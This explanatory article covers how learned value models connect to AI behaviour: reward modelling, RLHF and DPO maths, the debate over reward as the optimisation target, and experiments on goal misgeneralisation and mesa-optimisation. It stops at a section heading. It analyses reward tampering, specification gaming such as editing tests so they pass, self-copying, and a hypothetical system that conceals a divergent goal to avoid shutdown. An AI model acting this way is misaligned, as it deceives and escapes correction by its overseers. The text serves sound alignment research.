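# How a learned model of human values becomes, or fails to become, what an AI system optimises

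## What a value model is and three ways to connect it to action

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to get machines to infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, behaviour and corrections, because nobody can write all of it down as rules. The result is a *value model*, which is any learned representation of what people want. A system can have an accurate value model without acting on it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) draws an analogy with evolution: people understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, yet they still use contraceptives. Similarly, a machine that has learned what its designers meant needs a further mechanism to make it act on that knowledge.

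Suppose a household robot tidies a living room for an owner who wants the books back on the shelf but the half-finished jigsaw left on the table. No programmer could have anticipated the jigsaw. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a similar example, a robot that cleans a table. They warned that a simple hand-written formula over the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the people. The tidying robot's makers therefore train a model instead. It takes in an image of the finished room and returns one number, which is higher the better the room suits the owner. Engineers must separately decide how to use that number to control the robot's arms, and they have more than one way to do it.

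### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The symbols below are the usual ones, as in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

| Term | Plain meaning | For the robot | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | the situation at one moment | where every object in the room is | $s_t$ |
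| Action | what the system does next | lift the cup | $a_t$ |
| Policy | the mapping from situations to actions, in practice usually a neural network | the network that turns camera images into movements | $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ |
| Reward | a number for a single step | a point for each book on the shelf | $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ |
| Return | the rewards of a whole episode added up, with later ones usually counting for less | the total for an afternoon's tidying | $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with $0 < \gamma \le 1$ |
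| Utility | a number that ranks outcomes | how good the finished room is | $u(s) > u(s')$ when $s$ is the better outcome |

Reward and utility are easy to confuse because both assign numbers to good and bad, but they are used at different times. A *reward model* is a value model that scores an output or a course of action, and engineers use it mainly as a training signal. An agent uses a *utility function* when choosing what to do. For the utility function to be useful, the agent also needs a *world model*, a learned predictor of an action's consequences.

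The *agent's objective* is whatever the system's choices actually steer towards, including in situations unlike its training. It is distinct from the reward model, so a designer can know everything about the reward model and still be mistaken about the objective.

### Where the score comes from

The commonest method asks for comparisons. The owner looks at photographs of two tidied rooms, A and B, and picks the better one, which Christiano and colleagues found easier for people in some tasks than giving a numerical score. The model assigns the rooms scores $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the scores into a prediction of the choice:

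$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose room A scores 2.0 and room B scores 1.0. The predicted probability that the owner picks A is then $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or about 0.73. A gap of three points would make it 0.95, and equal scores would make it one half. If the owner picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's in proportion to the probability the model gave A. With a step size of 0.5, B rises to about 1.37 and A falls to about 1.63. Elo ratings in chess change in the same way after an upset. A neural network, however, computes every room's score from the same weights, so adjusting them for A and B also changes the scores of similar rooms. This is how a model trained on a few hundred answers can score rooms the owner has never seen.

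The method takes little human time. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people compared video clips one or two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games tested.

The formula also has limits. It uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every room's score changes no prediction. The model can learn that one room beats another, but it cannot learn from comparisons alone whether either is good enough. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Stanford book on learning from preferences, traces the formula to random noise of a particular shape in each judgement, and to the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Real people may not fit either assumption. Christiano and colleagues had to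 allow for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the model was developed for matches between players, and that it remains unclear why it should yield usable rewards for language models when people compare only a few of the possible responses. It is still the default, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), for example, adopts the 2017 set-up as the standard framework.

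Demonstrations are a second source of evidence. The owner tidies the room while the robot watches, and an algorithm searches for a utility function under which the owner's behaviour makes sense. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. But many utility functions fit the same behaviour. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), a shopper takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Only further information, for instance that he hates anchovies, favours one explanation over the other. The robot faces the same problem when its owner leaves a mug on the windowsill. People also can't demonstrate some tasks at all, such as how a machine with many oddly placed joints should move them.

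A value model can also learn from corrections. Suppose the robot puts the blanket in the cupboard, and the owner takes it out and spreads it on the sofa. The simplest approach is to treat this as another comparison, in which the owner prefers the room after the correction to the room before it, and use the same formula. An advantage of corrections is that they concern rooms the robot actually produces. A lack of correction is harder to use, because an owner who changes nothing may be content, busy or out.

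### Three questions about one score

However the makers obtain the score, a good answer to one question about it leaves others open.

The makers can test the value model's accuracy by holding back some of the owner's comparisons and checking its predictions against them. But a model can pass this test without having learned what it was meant to learn. Soares retold an old parable about a classifier that was trained to spot tanks hidden in woodland and passed its tests on held-back photographs. It had learned to detect brightness, because the photographer had taken the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one. A room score could fail in the same way if the owner photographed every untidy room in the evening.

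Even if a value model scores every outcome correctly, it may not become the agent's objective. If the mess was on the floor in every training room, a policy that learned only to clear floors would get full marks. In a house where the mess is on the table, that policy would clear the floor and leave the mess where it is.

*Does the value model stay accurate once something optimises it?* The owner compared only rooms that someone might ordinarily leave behind. A search for the highest possible score goes far beyond these and may find a room stripped of its furniture, which the model, trained on nothing like it, rates above every room the owner liked. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with people's judgements, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says this is why developers must restrain the optimisation.

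*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named the problems of closing two of these gaps. *Outer alignment* means closing the gap between the training objective and the goal the programmers intend, and *inner alignment* means closing the gap between the training objective and the trained system's own objective. A room score that is inaccurate, or that breaks down under heavy optimisation, is an outer alignment failure. The floor-clearing policy looks like an inner alignment failure, but the paper's definition covers only trained networks that search internally through options and rank them by an objective they represent. A robot might instead clear floors by a fixed routine, which would fall outside the definition even though it left the table just as cluttered.

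### Wiring the score to the robot

In a *trained-policy design*, the makers use the score as a training signal. The robot practises, mostly in simulation, and the reward model scores each finished room. A learning algorithm, often a policy gradient method, then adjusts the policy's weights so that the actions that led to high scores become more likely. At deployment, the robot carries only the policy, the network that turns camera images into movements. The reward model and the owner's comparisons stay at the factory, and the makers could delete them without changing how the robot moves. As Hubinger and colleagues stressed, the system's actions no longer depend on the training objective once training ends; the score can influence them only through the weights it helped to shape.

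Alternatively, the robot carries the score with it and consults it before acting. In the notation of Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, such an agent takes the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the world model's probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$. Say the robot could lift a vase onto a high shelf. The room with the vase on the shelf has utility 3, the room with the vase left where it is has utility 2, and a broken vase has utility −20. With a 5% chance of dropping it, lifting is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 20 = 1.85, so the robot leaves the vase alone. Change the −20 to −5 and lifting is worth 2.6, and the robot lifts it, with no retraining in between. Here the robot stores a world model and a utility function, and at deployment a planning algorithm runs both, predicting results and scoring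 them. It discards the comparisons that produced the score and, after each decision, the plans that lost.

The score can also stay open to revision. The robot then holds a probability distribution over many utility functions, each a different guess about the owner, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the owner does something, $h$:

$$P(u \mid h) \propto P(h \mid u)\, P(u)$$

A robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants a clear desk or wants the papers left out. It puts the papers in a drawer, and the owner takes them out again. If an owner who wants the papers out would do this with probability 0.8, and one who wants a clear desk would do it with probability 0.1, the robot's probability for "papers out" rises from 0.5 to 0.89. The robot stores this belief with a world model and a model of how people's wants show in their behaviour, and at deployment it plans and revises the belief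 at the same time. It discards no part of the value model outright, though the probability of guesses that the evidence contradicts falls towards zero.

This differs from planning with a fixed score only in that the machine keeps receiving information about the person's preferences at run time. Russell observed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that if no further evidence about the person can ever arrive, the robot may as well average its guesses into one utility function and maximise that. The formal version is the *assistance game*, a model of a person and an assistant who share one reward that only the person knows. A robot that uses a score to rate predicted results before acting has an *explicit-objective design*, whether the score is fixed or revisable.

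A real system can fit more than one of these categories. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while their policy trained, so the reward model changed during training. They described their method as a special case of the assistance framework in which the person can only state preferences. But a policy deployed without its reward model no longer learns from its owner through that model.

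### How the idea developed

Ng and Russell (2000) set out algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, put learned values at the centre of an agent's design. He argued that an agent built to maximise reward has a goal that does not match human goals, and so will often work against people. He proposed *value learners*, agents that maximise an initially unknown utility function once their designers have specified what counts as evidence about it. Soares (2015) developed the proposal into a system that models the world, rates the outcomes it could bring about and adjusts the ratings as labelled examples come in. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, identified a problem that does not arise in learning facts. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these may give it a reason to resist or manipulate the learning process. Russell's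 book *Human Compatible* (2019) made uncertainty part of the specification. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Dewey, Soares and Russell all had in mind an agent that refers to its value model when it chooses. Large-scale practice instead uses the value model to train the agent. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) split the problem into learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it. Language model developers similarly train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. According to Lambert, this is now one of several stages in a model's later training, alongside instruction tuning and a newer stage that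 rewards answers a program can check, and it is the dominant method for training on human preferences. In the standard recipe, the trained language model (the policy) answers users without using a reward model.

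## How a reward model shapes a policy during training

If a deployed language model runs without its reward model, anything it learned from the reward model must already be in its weights. It gets there through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a loop that developers repeat many thousands of times. In each pass, the reward model contributes only one number for each answer the policy writes.

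### One round of the loop

When a user asks a chatbot "How long should I boil an egg?", the language model is the policy, the question is the state and the answer is the action. Developers start with a model that has already learned to write by training on a large body of text, and keep a frozen copy of it, called the *reference policy*. Then they repeat four steps.

1. **Sample.** The policy writes several answers, choosing each word fragment at random according to its own probabilities. Say it writes four.
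2. **Score.** The reward model assigns each answer a number: 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5.
3. **Compute the advantage.** The training program subtracts a baseline, here the average score of 1.0, which leaves +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Some versions train a second network, called a critic, to predict the score, and use its prediction as the baseline.
4. **Update.** The program adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

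For a question $x$, an answer $y$, weights $\theta$ and advantage $A$, the *policy gradient* gives the direction of the adjustment:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average score the policy receives. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would make answer $y$ more likely, and it can be computed from the policy alone. The reward model contributes only $A$, which determines the size of the change and whether it makes $y$ more or less likely.

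Suppose a policy can give only two answers, one shorter than the other, each with probability 0.5, and has one adjustable number for each. It gives the short answer, which has an advantage of +1. With a step size of 0.5, the short answer's number rises by 0.25 and the long answer's falls by 0.25, which raises the short answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.62. An advantage of −1 would have lowered it to 0.38.

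Training makes an answer more likely when it scores above the baseline, even if the answer is bad. If four very bad answers score −5, −5, −5 and −3, and the baseline is their mean of −4.5, the last has an advantage of +1.5 and becomes more likely.

### The pull back towards the reference policy

Developers rarely maximise the score alone, since a policy can also raise it by exploiting the reward model's errors. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

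$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets its price. The best possible policy has a simple form:

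$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

With three possible answers, the numbers work out like this:

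| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Seven minutes for a yolk that is just set" | 0.20 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Three paragraphs on the sizes of eggs | 0.70 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| "It varies" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

At β = 1, the short answer has a weight of 0.20 × e² ≈ 1.48, the long answer 0.70 × e ≈ 1.90, and the third answer 0.10. The weights sum to 3.48, so the short answer's probability is 1.48/3.48 ≈ 0.42. Halving β weakens the penalty enough to make the short answer more likely than the long one.

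A fourth answer could score 10 but have only a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, its weight would be 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰, or about 485, compared with 16 for the other three together, so the formula would give it 97% of the probability. The formula uses the reward model's score for every possible answer, but training uses only the scores of sampled answers, so it can reinforce this one only if the policy produces it. If the answer stays as rare as it was at the start, a run that samples 100,000 answers to this question has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once.

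*Direct preference optimisation*, a method introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so when a person compares two answers to the same question, the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. Developers can then put the policy's own probabilities where the scores would go. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, they minimise

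$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The program samples nothing and needs no scoring network, and the updates depend only on the pairs in the data.

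With either method, the deployed policy runs without a reward model. Developers could keep one running, have the policy write sixteen answers and send the user the highest-scoring one, but that would be close to an explicit-objective design.

### What never reaches the policy

Suppose two teams train the tidying robot from the same starting weights, with the same rooms and random seed, and differ only in their reward functions. One team's function, $r_1$, deducts points for mess anywhere, while the other's, $r_2$, deducts points only for mess on the floor. As in the earlier example, all the mess in the training rooms is on the floor, and neither robot ever happens to put anything on a table.

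In the first round both robots have weights $\theta_0$, so with the same seed they make the same movements. The two functions give the resulting rooms the same scores, which produce the same advantages. The other factor in the update never depended on the reward function. Both teams therefore compute the same new weights, $\theta_1$, and the second round starts with identical robots again. Repeating the argument for each round gives:

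$$r_1(s,a) = r_2(s,a) \text{ for every visited } (s,a) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \theta_k^{(1)} = \theta_k^{(2)} \text{ for every round } k$$

Adding a critic does not make the two robots differ, because the critic learns from the same scores. The KL penalty does not make them differ either, because it compares two policies and does not depend on the reward function. The robots are identical at the end of training, so no test on them could reveal which team had the value model that was right about tables.

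How each robot behaves when it meets a cluttered table depends on its starting weights and on how its network generalises from the training rooms to a new one, not on the points that $r_1$ would have deducted. Making a reward model more accurate about situations that never arise in training therefore has no effect on the policy. The team that cares about tables has to put mess on some of them during training, so that the robots encounter situations where $r_1$ and $r_2$ give different scores.

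The result holds only if the two functions agree exactly on what training visits and training uses only the values of the scores. Some methods differentiate through the reward model, so its slope around a visited room also affects the update. Others score outcomes predicted by a world model, and those predicted rooms count as visited. Wider exploration also enlarges the visited set, though no training run covers everything a deployed system will meet.

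### Reward as reinforcement

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. A tidying robot would qualify if it chose to sit in a messy room while its score counter rose rather than tidy the room with the counter switched off. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. A reward-seeking policy, by contrast, represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

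Turner claims that reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, or, in his phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He says reward is not a kind of utility function, because it does not rank outcomes, and suggests that designers treat a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement. Part of his evidence is reward shaping, where engineers give points for intermediate steps, such as approaching a bookshelf, that nobody values for their own sake.

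"Reward is not the optimization target" describes reward as a signal that updates the policy's parameters, which follows closely from the policy gradient. The paper also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward intrinsically and above other things. This prediction does not follow from the policy gradient and needs its own argument, because an update rule that contains no goals is compatible with a network that acquires almost any goal, including reward.

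Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network while it is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the updates strengthen the computations that find rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot becomes able to understand that the button triggers the updates. Turner doubts that it would then seize the button, because training has never strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed. If the robot can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a button-presser, it can also predict that less rubbish would end up in bins, which by the standards it has then is a reason not to press it. He thinks people avoid hard drugs for much the same reason.

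Textbook theorems show that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm will arrive at the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that these conditions fail outside small problems. The theorems assume that the learner explores thoroughly enough for high reward anywhere to eventually influence its choices everywhere. A learner in the real world can't do this, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

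### The argument from selection

Turner rejects a more intuitive argument for expecting reward optimizers, which is that training keeps whatever scores well and so should produce systems that aim to score well. He gives evolution as a counterexample, as in Soares's analogy, because it selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training. For example, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

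Here, policies with different objectives satisfy the same reward function equally well, whereas in the example of the two robots, different reward functions left the same policy. If the training data can't distinguish an agent that wants the room tidy from one that wants the reward, they give no grounds for ruling out either.

A policy that pursues the task and one that pursues reward also tie only if reward and task coincide exactly, which real reward models do not achieve. Suppose that in 5% of cases the reward model scores a confident wrong answer above a correct one. Each time such a case comes up, the update favours a policy that picks whatever it predicts will score best over one that always answers correctly. The task-pursuing policy could still win under extra assumptions, for instance that the better-scoring strategy is harder for the network to represent, or that the agent already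 has a firm objective and avoids situations that would change it. Either could hold in a particular training run, but the policy gradient guarantees neither.

Some of the dispute is about whether reward is the target of the training algorithm or of the policy it produces. By Turner's account, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told an alignment workshop that trained policies maximise reward by default. One reader suggested that the two men meant different things, since the training algorithm does search for policies with high reward, even if the resulting policy aims at something else when it runs. Turner thought Bengio did mean the policies, but added that Bengio later seemed to back away from the claim. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, retracted his review and then restored it with a clarification. He still held that reward is not by definition the target, but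 he considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely and thought his review had made them sound improbable.

### Networks that plan for reward

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a world model. Although these methods do no planning themselves, they can train a network that does something close to it.

A machine has two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory is trained on it by policy gradient until it always pulls the left lever. If its weights are then frozen and the reward moves to the right lever, the network will keep pulling the left one forever. A second network has memory, receives its recent rewards as an input, and is trained by the same method while the reward switches levers often. With its weights also frozen, this network pulls the wrong lever a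 few times after a switch, gets no reward, and changes to the other. Policy gradient has taught it a procedure for finding the rewarded lever and pulling it.

So a model-free training algorithm does not guarantee a policy that ignores reward. The example is weaker evidence against the forecast. The network could learn to follow the payouts only because training included the switches and the payouts were among its inputs. The example also doesn't test whether the network would tamper with the payout counter if it could. The network pursues payouts in the kind of situation where it learned to do so, which does not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer.

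Turner accepts one clear exception, AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. He agrees that AIXI would maximise reward and seize control of the reward signal, but considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit. The exception covers any system that makes most of its decisions by searching directly for reward at run time. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero are harder to classify. They search many moves ahead, but a trained network evaluates most of the positions where the search stops, so they choose moves largely by a learned estimate of the result. Turner and his critics disagree about whether that counts as optimising reward.

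Steven Byrnes (2025) focuses on that learned estimate in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a response to David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal for agents that learn mostly from their own experience. When such an agent considers a plan, it usually evaluates it with its critic, the network trained to predict future reward. The reward function acts only after the agent has carried out the plan, by correcting the critic for next time. Training makes the critic approximate the reward function, but the two can diverge on plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes points out that for some plans, such as the agent copying itself elsewhere or editing its reward function, correcting the critic afterwards is too late.

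Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward function would rate the drug highly, but the learned critic rates it badly, and the person acts on the critic's rating. Some people also take naltrexone, which Byrnes describes as essentially editing their own reward function to match the critic. He agrees with Turner that a capable agent may not pursue its reward, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. A programmer who writes the reward function for such an agent can't tell from it what the agent will try to do, and the agent may alter the function.

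### What pretraining changes

Unlike the rubbish-collecting robot, language models are trained on a large amount of text before they receive any reward. Byrnes describes how this pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour. When the next letter in a training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. He argues that people copy one another because they want to, whereas a pretrained model copies human text with no reward involved. In the KL formula, this pretrained behaviour is represented by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the distribution that the scores can only reweight.

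In 2022, Turner argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if this happened early in training, when the agent would not yet have any concept of reward. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025) withdraws that argument because language models already have the concept from their pretraining text when reinforcement learning begins, so updates can strengthen computations that use it from the start. Turner also worries that models have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and may come to act it out. For these reasons, he now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022.

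He kept the rest of his position. He argues that most of what people call reward hacking in current models is *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test results straight into a program. A model can do this without aiming at the reward signal. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He would consider himself wrong if a published result showed that a system, trained in the standard way and not instructed to maximise reward, chose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the signal itself.

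That is a demanding standard, and a system could fall short of it and still be troubling. One reply to the 2025 essay describes models such as OpenAI's o3 as wanting to "solve the task", even by tricks that training never rewarded, as long as these seem to count as a solution. The commenter doubts that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could. But "the task" here includes passing a test by tampering with it, so it is closer to what training rewards than to what the user wanted.

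## When an accurate reward produces a policy with another goal

Even when a reward function scores every situation correctly, the policy trained on it can pursue a different goal. For example, a robot might clear floors but ignore tables, even though its reward model would have deducted points for mess on tables too. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

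Goal misgeneralisation differs from an ordinary breakdown because the agent remains competent. A robot that blundered into the furniture in a dimly lit house would have lost its abilities, and would cause only accidents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a capable agent with the wrong goal might be more dangerous, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The reward is not at fault either, since a misgeneralising policy scores badly on the reward that trained it, whereas a policy that exploits a flawed reward scores well on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems.

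*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure without relying on reinforcement learning. It occurs when a model in a new setting could do the intended task with a little tuning, but its behaviour fits a different task and not the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues proposed a more formal test, which compares how likely a goal-directed agent and an unoptimised device would be to produce the observed path. On paths they constructed in a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

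### Several goals fit the same data

Shah and colleagues give an example that needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It looks for weights on price, stops and night travel that would have produced the same bookings. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most. The assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2, which would describe someone who prefers higher prices and night flights. The table shows one of her past choices, followed by a new choice made up for illustration.

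| Flight | Price | Stops | At night | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, Alice chose it | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past, she rejected it | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past, she rejected it | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| New | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| New | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank the same past flight highest, the only one without a stop. Between the two new flights, the assistant books the expensive one at night. Alice made no mistakes in her choices, but she never chose between two non-stop flights. This assistant uses its learned weights whenever it books, so an explicit-objective design can also fail this way.

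In a neural network, the candidates are different settings of all its weights. When two settings score equally well in training but act differently elsewhere, which one the network ends up with depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

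Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy, another goal that correlates with the reward in training but not later. Nearly every realistic task meets both conditions, so which goal the policy learns depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect networks to favour proxies that are easier to detect than the real goal, or that give feedback more often.

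One of their experiments shows the bias almost in isolation. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, leaving aside cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. It is hard to call this an error by the agent, because nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

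### Networks that are themselves optimisers

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a more specific mechanism. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that score well. On a task that rewards planning, it may find a network that is also an optimiser, with its own internal search and objective. They called such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Training scores only the network's outputs, so it can preserve any mesa-objective that produces well-rewarded actions during training.

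Shah and colleagues imagine a worst case with two very knowledgeable systems. One does its task as intended, while the other has a different goal and knows that its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. Both act identically throughout training, so the developers cannot tell which one they have, even with a perfect scoring function. The argument shows that such a system is possible, but not how likely training is to produce one.

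Goal misgeneralisation does not require explicit search. A policy built from reflexes, such as running right and jumping at obstacles, will run past a coin as reliably as one that plans a route to the far wall. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, which they treat as a separate phenomenon. A mesa-optimiser might have exactly the right objective, and could still pursue it by unwelcome means, as a forecasting system would if it made its own predictions come true. Shah and colleagues instead class mesa-optimisation as the type of goal misgeneralisation that involves explicit search. The disagreement is largely about definitions, and it disappears if mesa-optimisation is defined broadly enough.

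Planning affects how much harm a wrong goal can do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned world model and a systematically biased reward model. A better world model makes its plans succeed more often, so it pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Knowing people better does not necessarily help either. In a hypothetical case from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and acquires the goal of booking restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she prefers video calls but still books restaurants and tries to persuade her to go.

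### Coins, cheese and a sum

The best-known demonstrations are several years old, and most used small game-playing networks. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

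The researchers then put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels. Changing 2% of levels made agents miss the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents also learned to find coins anywhere if the training coins appeared throughout the last 20% of each level. In the same replication, an agent trained only with coins at the end earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it had been collecting the displaced coins mostly by bumping into them.

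The agents might have learned to reach the wall rather than to run right, since the coin had always sat beside a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Its critic, however, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. One accurate reward had thus left the policy and the critic with different wrong goals. This is a difficulty for the kind of agent that Byrnes discusses, which evaluates its plans with a critic.

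A little variety in training helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the training cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner had already become an unreliable clue to where the cheese was.

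Access to the reward at run time may not correct the problem. Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a 3D game that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it had learned to follow a partner that visited them in that order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose wrongly, the agent still followed and scored far worse than random movement. Its inputs included its past rewards throughout, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake. The network with two levers, by contrast, did respond to its rewards, because using them had been useful in training.

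Shah and colleagues also produced the effect in a language model without any reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, it tended to ask "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to answer once it had every value. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Ten examples in a prompt are weak grounds for attributing a goal to a model. The case mainly shows that several rules can fit the same examples even when no reward is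 involved.

Most of these cases were designed to produce goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues say that the cases therefore show little about how often it happens in practice.

### How many revealing levels are enough

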